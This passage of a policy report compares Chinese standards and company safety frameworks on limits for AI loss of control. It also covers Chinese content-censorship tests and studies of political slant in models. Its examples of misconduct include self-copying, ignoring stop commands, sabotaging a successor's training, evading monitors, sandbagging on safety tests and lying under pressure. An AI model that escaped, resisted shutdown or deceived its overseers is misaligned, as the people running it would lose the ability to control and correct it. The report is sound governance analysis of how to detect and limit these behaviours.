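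The severity of an incident depends on the importance of the services or data affected, the business loss and the harm to society. For example, large-scale misinformation that threatens national security is at the top level, and a mass leak of sensitive personal data is one level lower. Companies should set up response teams, hold drills and monitor their models' inputs, outputs and parameters in real time. When an incident occurs, they may have to suspend the service or retrain the model.

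These are concrete responses, but AI Safety in China found no reference to loss of control in the guide. If a model copied itself to a rented server on a Friday night and did nothing else until Monday, the incident would be minor by all three measures, because no customer would lose service, no money would go missing and nobody would be hurt. By Monday, though, the developer might have lost its best chance to delete the copy. A scale based on damage suits a data leak, where the harm starts at once, but an escaped model may do nothing harmful until it is too late to stop it. Suspending the original service would not stop the copy.

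### Standards still to come

An item on frontier risks (those of the most capable models) in a planning paper, such as the AI Safety Standards System draft of January 2025, can show that TC260 intends to work on the subject. But developers have nothing to measure until a drafting group writes the standard.

TC260's 90-page report on agents gives a better idea of what such standards might contain. AI Safety in China notes that TC260 groups the threats by whether an agent is perceiving, planning, remembering or acting. TC260 recommends ways for people to intervene and limits on autonomy. A limit could, for example, forbid the grid agent to disconnect more than 5 per cent of customers without an engineer's approval. That would reduce the harm from a disobedient agent even if nobody had detected its disobedience, provided the agent could not rewrite the rule.

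Besides the testing standard, TC260 plans one on the security of several agents working together. It has also drafted a practice guide on how agents interact and opened it for two weeks of comments on 29 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee opened consultation on Network Security Standard Practice*.

China's best prospect for a working limit is the mandatory standard on agents, which SAC also plans to publish in English as *General security requirements for artificial intelligence agent application*. A report carried by Xinhua says the standard aims to turn broad red lines into requirements that companies can implement and testers can check. It is to provide a legal basis for supervision and market access. Nobody could lawfully sell an agent that failed it, a much stronger response than any in the practice guides.

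However, the standard covers agent products and services for the public, which would probably exclude the power-grid agent and almost certainly exclude an agent that a laboratory uses only for its own research. The risks in the Xinhua report are leaks, loss of control over permissions, misuse of tools and departures from the intended goal. Such a departure could include resistance to shutdown, but it could also be an ordinary misunderstanding, such as booking the wrong flight.

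As with self-copying, the number of trials would matter. Suppose the standard required an agent to obey every stop command during testing. An agent that ignores 2 per cent of them would pass a 20-command test about two times in three, but it would pass a 200-command test less than one time in 50. Testers would also have to give some commands in the middle of a task, when stopping would keep the agent from finishing, and watch for agents that behave well only because they recognise the test.

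The table applies the four-part test to each text, with loss of control as the harm.

| Text | Named harm | Measurable trigger | Test method | Required response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grading draft (July 2026) | Not a separate domain | Five levels, but for harm in general | None specific to loss of control | None reported |
| Draft guide on applications (January 2026) | Yes, as a principle | No | No test of shutdown | Plans for takeover, rollback and shutdown |
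| Emergency response guide (2025) | No | Damage already done | Monitoring, but not for loss of control | Suspend the service or retrain the model |
| Standards System draft (2025) | At most as a future subject | No | No | No |
| Standards proposed in the agent report | Indirectly, through limits on autonomy | Not yet | A testing standard is planned | Human intervention, without details |
| Mandatory agent standard (due December 2027) | Uncertain | Promised for red lines in general | Promised for red lines in general | Ban on sale of agents that fail |

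### A proposal to add thresholds

Zhang and colleagues, six researchers at Chinese, British and American institutions, found a similar gap. China requires assessments before launch and reports of incidents, but they judge that its rules mainly address harmful content and security failures. They consider preparation for catastrophe during research and development underdeveloped. They define a catastrophe as an event on the scale of a major natural disaster, with at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage.

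As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose requiring developers of advanced models to keep a frontier safety policy, another name for a company safety framework. The developer would set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and commit in advance to the protection it would add at each one. China's Emergency Response Law divides emergencies into four phases: prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. Zhang and colleagues argue that the thresholds and planned safeguards belong to prevention, and that regular tests would provide the monitoring.

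Zhang and colleagues propose enforcing this through the filing procedure. Regulators could add the safety policy to the documents a developer already has to keep, and add tests for dangerous capabilities to the assessment of the 31 risks. The policy would have to include several thresholds above the model's current abilities, so the developer would choose its safeguards before it had a finished product to launch. Zhang and colleagues suggest using a test suite that the Shanghai AI Laboratory has already built.

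Such a rule could pass the four-part test. It might name self-copying as the danger, set the threshold at 60 per cent of a fixed set of tasks and require the developer to cut off the model's network access. But Zhang and colleagues do not say whether the state or each developer would set the threshold. If developers set it, a company could still set it at 90 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues cite the numerical thresholds in GB/T 45654-2025 as evidence that regulators are willing to set standards based on capability. This is weak evidence, because the assessment checks samples of training data and answers for unacceptable material, and counting bad answers is much easier than finding out what a model can do. Their other precedent, the warning in TC260-003, is more relevant. It covered self-copying, malware, and biological or chemical weapons, so a new standard could start from concerns that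 TC260 has already put in writing.

The filing procedure also comes late, since the developer's staff may have used the model for months by then. Zhang and colleagues recommend regular tests, suspending both internal and public access in an emergency, and monitoring data centres for signs that a model is copying itself. Regulators would need powers beyond the present filing rules to require all of these measures. Zhang and colleagues also suggest a future AI law, which could grant those powers.

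They acknowledge that capability thresholds work best for dangers that people have anticipated and can measure. Companies that test themselves may also under-report what they find, and government-imposed rules may become rigid.

### Whether grading has to come first

A defender of TC260's approach could reply that regulators must sort AI systems by risk before they can impose duties on the dangerous ones. In a July 2026 article carried by Xinhua, Zhao Zhiguo, a former chief engineer of the industry ministry, called for graded management of high-risk agents. He warned that the risk had grown from technical faults to decisions going out of control, and wanted clear responsibilities for agents' developers, deployers and operators.

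China already pairs grading with requirements in network security. The national standard GB/T 22240 explains how to grade a system, and GB/T 22239 sets baseline protection requirements. TC260 refers AI operators to both in its January guide. A grading standard for AI could likewise be followed by a standard that sets requirements.

China may also introduce new duties for agents. According to Zhao Jingwu's *合理配置智能体应用中网络安全保护义务* (2026), a column in Legal Daily, the country's new five-year plan for information technology calls for risk assessments in key fields and better procedures for assessing and filing agents. If officials refused to file any top-level agent until it had passed a shutdown test, the grade would become part of a working limit. China Briefing reports that in July 2026 TC260 also sought drafters for documents on AI in finance, health care and broadcasting. These documents could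 set different requirements for each level.

Still, some limits do not need a grading system. A threshold on self-copying applies to any model that crosses it, whether the model runs a power grid or has no application at all, so regulators could set one without first grading harmless chatbots. The case for grading first is stronger for expensive duties such as outside testing, which few people would want to impose on a school's translation app.

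The argument that grading was the first stage of a limit on loss of control would be more convincing if the final grading standard assigned a higher level to systems that resist shutdown in tests, or if a regulation required independent testing before any top-level application launched. It would be stronger evidence still if officials refused a filing because of such a test. The argument will be much harder to believe if the mandatory agent standard covers leaks and permissions but includes no test of whether agents stop on command.

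## Loss-of-control limits in industry and consensus documents

The formal standards bodies outside China have set no limit on loss of control either. The existing limits come from developers' own policies and from a voluntary framework written in Shanghai. Some are more precise than anything TC260 has published, but a company can weaken its own limits, and Anthropic and Meta have both done so.

### Formal standards

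No published SC 42 or IEEE standard appears to name a capability at which a developer must stop. ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894 leave the criteria to each organisation. Two less familiar documents address the subject more directly.

SC 42's ISO/IEC TS 8200, published in 2024, covers the controllability of automated AI systems, including how an operator can observe the system, how control passes between the system and a person, and how engineers can verify that the handover works. The specification would help a power company plan how its engineers take over from a grid agent. But it sets no threshold for a model's abilities, so it gives developers no reason to withhold a model that can copy itself. It is also only a Technical Specification, not an International Standard.

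IEEE 7009-2024 covers fail-safe design, which means building an autonomous system to do little harm when something goes wrong. IEEE began the project to provide ways of measuring how safely a system fails, on a scale from weak to strong. This supplies part of a test method, but IEEE has not turned it into a limit. A buyer could do so by refusing any agent with a weak result.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) suggests that standards organisations and auditors could review developers' safety arguments until governments arrange something stronger. This would require them to judge whether a company had made a good case that its model was safe, which is harder than checking a score against a threshold.

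### Anthropic's first limit and what replaced it

Company safety frameworks are much more specific about dangerous capabilities. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an organisation that tests AI models for such capabilities, compares twelve frameworks. Nine contain capability thresholds and eight contain conditions for halting development. Most of the thresholds concern biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Fewer developers test whether a model can copy itself or deceive the people who built it.

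Anthropic's first policy, of September 2023, came close to the invented limit on self-copying and specified a harm, a trigger, a test and a response. It covered "autonomous replication and adaptation", the ability of a model to copy itself, obtain resources and keep going without help. The trigger was a 50 per cent success rate on a listed set of tasks, and a model that reached it would need the next level of safeguards. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if those safeguards were not ready.

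The limit lasted about a year. In October 2024 Anthropic turned the threshold into a "checkpoint" that would prompt more testing and faster preparation but no longer automatically trigger stronger safeguards. Anthropic said it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threat, and that it now thought the original level of ability did not justify the extra protection.

In the same revision, Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance. Its staff would instead argue that a model was far enough from each threshold, because a fixed test might miss a new danger or trigger too early. This is a reasonable response to numerical limits going out of date, but it makes the company harder to check. Anyone can see that 55 per cent is more than 50, but an outsider needs to know the subject well to find the flaw in a long safety argument.

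Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The 2026 policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

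Anthropic argues that the total risk depends on every developer. In its view, if a careful company paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. But every developer can make this argument about the others, and if all of them accept it, none will pause.

Anthropic has promised to delay highly capable models only under conditions that depend on its competitors. It will delay such a model as needed if it has clear evidence that nobody else is about to build one. If others are close, and it has strong evidence that all of them can show they have contained catastrophic risk, it will delay until its own protections match theirs. Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other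 cases, but this leaves the decision open when commercial pressure is likely to be greatest.

#### The thresholds in the 2026 policy

Version 3.4 of the policy, effective from 8 July 2026, has two thresholds that relate to loss of control. One covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have access to sensitive assets, some autonomy and some capacity for subterfuge. It addresses the risk that such a system could carry out sabotage that permanently raises the odds of a later catastrophe. For instance, a model used inside an AI company might tamper with its successor's training and with the evidence staff use to judge whether the successor is safe.

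This describes loss of control well, and it covers internal use, which the planned Chinese standard on agents probably does not. But it has no measurable trigger. The recommended response is a strong argument that the model will not carry out such sabotage, and Anthropic itself plans to report on its models' abilities, tendencies and monitoring.

The threshold for automated research is more exact. Anthropic would consider it crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress had doubled in speed, probably because of automated research, and seemed likely to accelerate further.

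"Doubled" here means that two years of progress would fit into one. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power as the year before, and better algorithms make that power three times as effective. Together these give a ninefold improvement, so a year at double speed would give a 9 × 9, or 81-fold, improvement. The comparison is with both the pace Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest pace it has seen without much help from AI over at least three generations of models.

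In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the second condition depends on the overall pace. The condition would not be met if AI made research dramatically faster but a chip shortage slowed it by the same amount. Anthropic reasons that the trend would probably continue at the same speed. However, the company might by then depend on models for most of its research, and the pace could jump as soon as more chips arrived. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold has been difficult to define in practice.

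Anthropic's plan for a model that crosses the threshold does not include an automatic halt. The company would keep and analyse logs of all its critical development work, test its models systematically for dangerous tendencies and publish risk reports that an outside expert reviews. These measures could reveal that a model was sabotaging research, but the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy would decide how to respond. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must also approve the report if the case for continuing rests largely on the risks that other developers already pose.

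### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, also covers AI that speeds up AI research, with two levels for "AI self-improvement". METR's comparison shows that OpenAI requires safeguards before deployment at the "High" level and during development at the "Critical" level, whether or not it plans to release the model.

A model reaches the Critical level if it can do AI research fully automatically, or if it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI committed to halting further development at that point until it had specified adequate safeguards, which is a stronger response than Anthropic's current one. But waiting for several months of progress at five times the 2024 pace would mean recognizing the danger late, because models could become far more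 capable in that time.

OpenAI's framework treats self-copying, deliberate underperformance and undermining safeguards as research subjects and sets no separate thresholds for them. A model that disabled its shutdown script would therefore not cross the self-improvement threshold unless it was also very good at AI research.

Google DeepMind addresses loss of control more directly in version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025. The framework includes "critical capability levels" for misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Google DeepMind looks for situational awareness (understanding where and how the model is running) and stealth (the ability to get around basic oversight). A model reaches a critical level when Google DeepMind can no longer rule out that, with these abilities, it could significantly undermine human control.

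That wording puts the burden of proof on the developer, because uncertainty is enough to trigger the level. But it doesn't specify how much evidence would rule the danger out. Two teams could run the same tests on the same model, see it evade a monitor in three trials out of 100, and disagree about whether it had reached the level. One proposed response is to have a program monitor the reasoning the model writes down before it acts. This works only as long as the model does its important thinking in writing that the monitor can understand.

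### Meta's two-stage test

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the April 2026 revision of its safety framework, counts a situation as loss of control only if people have no feasible way to get control back and the system could have a large effect on the real world. The first version, from February 2025, did not cover loss of control.

Meta focuses on two controls, testing a model before deployment and monitoring it afterwards, rather than on listing possible catastrophes. Many routes to catastrophe would require defeating these controls. This focus makes the problem easier to measure, because a laboratory can test whether a model fools a monitor without guessing what the model would do next.

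Testers first run some fairly simple checks on a model. They test whether it can consistently complete software tasks that would take a professional two hours or more, and whether it can change its results on a safety test when they encourage it to. They also give it a main task and a conflicting side task, such as repairing a program for a user while sending a file somewhere the user has not approved. A model that does both well has shown that it could hide misconduct behind useful work.

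Any one of these results leads Meta to run harder tests of whether the model can do the work of a senior research engineer, recognise that it is being tested and adapt its behaviour, or bypass a monitor without detection. If Meta is uncertain whether the model is capable of evasion, it assumes that it is, as Google DeepMind does. The two-hour threshold is low for leading models in 2026, so most new ones will probably go straight to the harder tests.

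Meta's tests are more concrete than Google DeepMind's, but its response has become milder. In the first version, the measure for a model at the "critical" level was "Stop". In the second, it is "Develop with Mitigations", and Meta may continue once it has validated safeguards that bring the risk down to an acceptable level. Meta also lowered the threshold for the critical and high levels, from a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe to one that would "substantially contribute" to it, so more models should face restrictions.

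Meta's framework has no equivalent of the hypothetical limit. Meta lists copying itself, stealing its own files and acquiring resources as ways a model could escape containment, but classes them as emerging risks that need more research before thresholds can be set. A model that completed all 20 self-copying tasks would not cross a loss-of-control threshold at Meta on that result alone.

### What a score on MASK measures

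xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and now part of SpaceX, chose a single number. In its 2025 policy, the criterion for deploying a model was a dishonesty rate below one in two on MASK, a public benchmark from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. METR's comparison lists loss of control as one of the two main risks in xAI's policy.

MASK separates lying from being wrong. Testers first ask a model neutral questions to find out what it believes, then pressure it to say something else, for example by telling it to promote a product it believes is faulty. An answer that contradicts the model's stated belief counts as a lie. A false answer that matches its belief counts as a mistake, and avoiding the question doesn't count as lying.

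The benchmark has advantages as a basis for a limit because outsiders can run it and the company cannot easily dispute the numerical result. Honesty also matters for control because developers rely on what models report about their own work.

A model could do well on MASK and still be out of control. A model that disables its shutdown script, but admits this whenever anyone asks, would pass xAI's test. A model that stops on every command would fail if it lied in 60 per cent of its answers when its operator told it to defend a bad product. Those lies would be a form of obedience, since the pressure to lie comes from the instructions.

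The permitted rate of lying is also very high. A model could lie on 499 of 1,000 questions and pass. A single lie at the wrong moment, such as a false report that no copies of the model are running elsewhere, might be enough to cause a loss of control. A model that recognises the benchmark could also behave better during the test than afterwards.

Meta has adopted a similar measure. For models that have shown certain abilities, its criteria include a score of at least 40 per cent on MASK and at most 50 per cent on the Agent Misalignment test. If the MASK score is the share of answers without a lie, a model could lie in up to 600 of 1,000 answers and still meet the threshold, which is more than xAI allows. Meta describes both figures as illustrative and considers them together with its other tests when deciding whether to deploy a model.

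### What developers have promised together

A joint promise could solve the problem that Anthropic describes, because no company would have to stop alone. In May 2024, sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and four more joined later. Each company promised to set its own threshold for intolerable risk, rather than adopt a common one, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that threshold.

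The Frontier Model Forum has taken the same approach. Its 2025 technical report on risk taxonomies and thresholds discusses how developers can define dangerous capabilities and decide when a model has reached them. The report gives members a shared vocabulary, but each still sets its own thresholds. A common limit on self-copying would be easier to agree on in the Forum than in SC 42 because the Forum's members have the models and the test results, but they are also the firms the limit would restrain.

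#### The September 2026 calls to slow down

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another on 12 September 2026. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman backed a call for slower development by Anthropic's Dario Amodei. But it was unclear how far the companies would go in setting new limits, according to *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* (The Business Times, 2026).

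Any of the companies could in theory have slowed down immediately. Huamani and Chan (2026) explain in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that competition, the prospect of record stock-market listings and a White House determined to stay ahead of China all discouraged this, so the proposals depended on companies acting together and to some extent on regulation. The leaders had agreed on a general direction, but not on how fast to move or what test result would require anyone to slow down.

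In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls proposing a three-step plan. Companies would give embedded outside evaluators access similar to employees', democratic governments would work with industry to govern the pace of AI, and the United States would seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls. Anthropic could take only the first step alone, and committed to it. Embedded evaluators could notice that a model had crossed a line before the company announced it, which would strengthen any existing limit.

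By November, Amodei was proposing legislation that would include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. That limit could become a catastrophic-risk line if lawmakers specified how to measure the speed. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Anthropic delayed its latest model by six weeks at the end of the month, and that Amodei said he might delay it further if the company was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. The company itself would judge whether that progress was sufficient.

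#### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord that Trump called "morally binding". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) describes four voluntary steps, including strong internal controls, an independent external auditor to assess whether those controls work, and a board committee to evaluate the auditor's reports.

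The reported steps do not specify a capability at which a company must stop, so an auditor would have no common limit for measuring a company's controls. Two companies that allowed different rates of lying on MASK could both receive a good report. Certification under ISO/IEC 42001 has the same weakness.

The signatories wrote that it may make sense to turn the steps into laws over time, but on the same day Trump promised that the government would not limit AI development. He planned to appoint someone to oversee the accord and a committee of about ten people to oversee the whole enterprise, but they could not impose penalties because the accord creates only a moral obligation.

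Under the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a public text drafted with industry's participation, signatories define their own measurable risk tiers, including at least one that their model has not yet reached.

### Red and yellow lines from Shanghai

In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, published the voluntary Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. Its "red lines" are thresholds that no model should cross, and its "yellow lines" give early warning that a model is approaching a red line.

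The lines divide models into three zones. A developer can deploy a model in the green zone and keep monitoring it. In the yellow zone, it has to strengthen its safeguards and control who uses the model. In the red zone, it has to suspend development, deployment or both. To place a model in a zone, assessors consider its test results, where it will run and where the threat comes from.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory also published results from testing a range of models for self-replication, strategic deception and uncontrolled AI research, all of which bear on loss of control. Most models were in the green zone for self-replication and deception, some reasoning models were in the yellow zone, and none crossed a red line. These results are from 2025 and are weak evidence about the models of late 2026, but they show that a Chinese institution can already do this kind of testing.

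The framework calls for a stronger response than Meta's or Anthropic's current policies, though no other developer has to follow it. Its best route to wider influence may be TC260, because Zhou Bowen, who directs the laboratory, also chairs the committee's AI working group. He could bring the red lines into a standard, and the CAC and other departments would then have to decide whether to support them.

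The AI Industry Alliance, whose secretariat is at the think tank CAICT, has involved more companies, but its safety commitments are less precise. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed them in December 2024. The companies promised to set up safety teams, test their models, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their models and support research on advanced risks. The commitments cover similar subjects to the Seoul commitments but include no threshold.

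The table applies the four-part test to these documents, again with loss of control as the harm.

| Document | Named harm | Measurable trigger | Test method | Required response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TS 8200 and IEEE 7009 (2024) | Failure to control a system or make it fail safely | No | Partly | None tied to a capability |
| Anthropic (2023) | Self-copying | 50% success rate | Listed tasks | Stronger safeguards or a pause |
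| Anthropic (July 2026) | Sabotage and runaway AI research | For research only | Judgement based on evidence | Reports and monitoring, with delay in some cases |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | Self-improvement | Five times the 2024 pace | Partly | Halt until safeguards are specified |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Undermining human control | No | Tests of awareness and stealth | Further safeguards, such as monitoring |
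| Meta (April 2026) | Evading tests and monitors | Partly | Two stages | Validated safeguards |
| xAI (2025) | Loss of control, represented by lying | Dishonesty rate of 50% or more on MASK | Public benchmark | No deployment |
| White House accord (2026) | None reported | No | Audit of company controls | None reported |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI (2025) | Self-copying, deception and uncontrolled research | Red and yellow lines | Yes, with judgement | Suspension |
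| AI Industry Alliance (2024) | Advanced risks in general | No | Testing in general | No |

### Who was first, most precise and free to withdraw

Anthropic's policy of 19 September 2023 came first, three months before the first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and almost six months before scientists in Beijing proposed their red line on self-copying. The Shanghai red lines followed in July 2025. TC260 had mentioned self-copying in TC260-003 in early 2024 but set no limit on it.

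Anthropic's first policy set the most precise limit aimed directly at loss of control. Among the later company texts, OpenAI's 2025 framework comes closest to a complete limit because it includes a measurable pace and a halt, though it tracks only one way people might lose control. xAI's number is easier to check than either company's limit, but it doesn't measure loss of control.

Every developer can withdraw its own limit. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company must publish the new version by the day it takes effect. It issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. At Meta, two executives confirm an update, and the company then publishes it with a justification. Neither procedure gives anyone outside the company a vote.

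Legislation has begun to restrict this freedom slightly. According to METR's comparison, California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that includes thresholds for catastrophic capabilities. A company that ignores its framework may therefore break the law, but it still sets its own thresholds.

No single company or country could withdraw a limit from an SC 42 standard, because the national bodies would have to agree. TC260's secretariat could replace a practice guide fairly easily, but changes to a mandatory national standard would have to go through other parts of the government. The documents hardest for a developer to change are the ones that still lack a loss-of-control limit. If the Chinese standard on agents includes a test of whether they stop on command, that test could become the first such limit that developers must meet and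 cannot rewrite.

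## Separating political content control from safety

TC260-003 and its successor, GB/T 45654-2025, set numerical limits on unacceptable material in training data and answers. The safety assessment behind a Chinese chatbot's filing relies on these limits. The unacceptable material includes content that is unlawful almost anywhere, as well as criticism of the Chinese state.

### The 31 risks

The list of 31 risks that TC260 published in TC260-003 passed almost unchanged into the national standard.

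| Category | Risks |
|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values (8) | Subversion of state power or the socialist system; harm to national security, interests or image; separatism or harm to unity and stability; terrorism or extremism; ethnic hatred; violence, obscenity or pornography; false and harmful information; other illegal content |
| Discrimination (9) | By ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation or health; other discrimination |
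| Commercial violations (5) | Infringement of intellectual property; breaches of business ethics; disclosure of trade secrets; monopolistic or unfair competition; other violations |
| Violations of other people's rights (7) | Harm to physical or mental health; misuse of a person's likeness; damage to reputation; damage to honour; breaches of privacy; misuse of personal information; other violations |
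| Failure to meet the needs of sensitive services, such as medical advice (2) | Grossly inaccurate content; unreliable content that does not help the user |

Three of the 31 risks mainly protect the political order: subversion, harm to the nation's security or image, and separatism. Even these have ordinary uses, since every state guards military secrets. "False and harmful information" and "other illegal content" could serve political or ordinary purposes. They would cover a fake cancer cure, but also an accurate protest report that officials call a rumour. The other 26 fall under ordinary criminal law, consumer protection and civil rights. Many countries have laws against inciting terrorism, leaking personal data and infringing copyright, though the details differ.

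None of the 31 listed risks involves loss of control. A bomb recipe might count as promoting terrorism or endangering health, but the list does not mention biological or chemical weapons, or models that deceive people or copy themselves. Outside the list, TC260-003 includes a warning about such dangers, but AI Safety in China (2025) noted that the final national standard omits it.

Politics carries more weight than the number of risks suggests, because the tests favour the first category. A company's list of banned keywords should contain at least 200 for each of the eight risks in that category and 100 for each kind of discrimination, with no minimum for the other categories. These minimums add up to only 2,500 of the 10,000 keywords a company needs. The company can choose the rest, and will probably favour whatever it expects the regulator to check.

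### The tests and their numbers

The table gives the main figures in TC260's national standard, which match those in TC260-003.

| Item | Minimum size | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 10,000 keywords, updated weekly | Covers the 17 risks in the first two categories |
| Questions for testing answers | 2,000, updated monthly | Covers all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500, updated monthly | Covers the same 17 risks as the keywords |
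| Questions the model should answer | 500 | Covers China's political system, history and culture, among other subjects |
| Training data checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Model's answers | 1,000 questions for each method of checking | At least 90% acceptable |
| Refusal of questions it should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
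| Refusal of questions it should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

A model that refused every question about Chinese politics would do well on the first limit on refusals but fail the second, because the questions it should answer include some on China's political system and "heroic martyrs". To pass both, it has to discuss these subjects in a way an assessor finds acceptable.

Under the national standard, a company should also reject any source of training data in which more than 5 per cent of the sampled material is illegal or "unhealthy". Unlike TC260-003, the standard does not bar companies from training on information that China blocks under its cybersecurity rules. It also lets each provider decide how many forbidden inputs should lead to measures such as suspending a user, whereas TC260-003 specified three in a row or five in a day. But the national standard adds a duty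 to install keyword filters on phones and other devices that run a model locally.

The numbers are not all equally binding. TC260-003 required the pass rates but only recommended sizes for the keyword list and question banks, so a company with fewer keywords than recommended could still report that it fully met the requirements. The national standard keeps the 90 per cent pass rate for answers in its main text and puts the other pass rates and the limits on refusals in an annex that guides assessors.

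### What a test of 1,000 prompts can miss

Suppose a model gives a catastrophic answer, such as working instructions for making a dangerous pathogen, to one in every 10,000 prompts on average. The chance that any one prompt does not produce such an answer is 0.9999, so the chance that a test of 1,000 independent prompts finds none is 0.9999 to the power 1,000, or about 90 per cent.

Testers who asked 2,000 questions, the minimum size of the whole bank, would still miss the problem 82 per cent of the time. They would need about 30,000 prompts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. A service that handled a million prompts a day would give about 100 such answers daily.

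Even if the test did find the answer, the model would pass. One bad answer in 1,000 leaves a pass rate of 99.9 per cent, and the model could give 99 more and still pass. This tolerance is reasonable for biased remarks, which the company can correct later, but far too high when a single answer could help someone kill thousands of people.

The choice of questions matters even more than their number. If the model goes wrong only when asked about pathogens, a tester could find the problem with 50 questions about pathogens but not with a million about history. Testing for loss of control requires practical tasks like those in the self-copying example, because a model's answers are poor evidence of what it can do.

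### The ministry's benchmark of July 2026

A newer government project will test models more aggressively but seems to keep the same list of harms. Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that a research centre under the industry ministry began recruiting companies and experts in July to build a safety benchmark. The centre said existing frameworks could not meet complex governance needs.

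The benchmark has six dimensions: content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. It will cover 31 risks in five categories. These are very probably the risks in GB/T 45654-2025, since the numbers match and the centre helped draft that standard. None of the dimensions is human control. "Value alignment" could include it, but in a Chinese benchmark the phrase could equally mean agreement with core socialist values.

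The methods are more promising for safety. The centre plans to combine human oversight with stress tests and fuzzing, in which software generates large numbers of unusual inputs. It also wants to curb jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. Automation could make it practical to test 30,000 prompts, and the same techniques would work on questions about weapons if the centre added such questions.

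### Refusal and slant in Chinese models

Chinese models refuse or slant political answers more often than foreign ones, but the size of the difference depends heavily on the model and the language. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, generally asking each question in 100 separate conversations. When the questions were in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60 per cent of the time, DeepSeek's 36 per cent, Baidu's 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. No American model refused more than 3 per cent of the time.

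Pan and Xu also counted answers that failed to convey the key facts. DeepSeek's rate was about 22 per cent, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the American models they scored. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

The gap in refusals was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, so weaker technology or different customers are unlikely to explain all of it. ChatGLM, which refused least, was the only Chinese model in the study released before the Interim Measures took effect. This fits the view that regulation increased refusals, but Pan and Xu caution that their study cannot prove it. Three of their four Chinese models date from 2023.

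The refusal rate has since become a poor measure of political control. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models that can interpret images, seven of them Chinese, in 21,708 trials. An AI judge separately recorded refusals and answers that promoted the Chinese government's account, such as calling a column of tanks in central Beijing a military parade. Across four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, refusals fell overall while pro-government answers became much more common.

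| Model | Refused | Advanced the official account |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.6% | 33.0% |

The four models are small and differ in size and partly in design. Slant is also hard to judge. Three human experts agreed closely on what counted as a refusal but much less on what counted as slant. The main AI judge rated the Chinese models' answers as slanted 3.2 times as often as the other models' answers, while a second judge did so 1.6 times as often. Both found more slant when the prompt was in Chinese.

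TC260's limit on refusals may have contributed to the change in the Qwen models, since a developer whose model has to answer political questions has good reason to teach it acceptable answers. But the limit cannot fully explain the change, because it was already in TC260-003 in February 2024, before Alibaba released any of the four models.

Tests of newer models give similar results, with exceptions. In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, Ozerov (2026) asked models hundreds of sensitive questions and found that most of the recent Chinese models rarely refused but often endorsed official positions. DeepSeek's latest model still refused often, and GLM-5.3 Flash answered "Yes" when asked whether China violates human rights. Chinese models leaned less towards the government when asked in English, and generally also when the testers told them they were working in the United States or ran them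 as coding agents.

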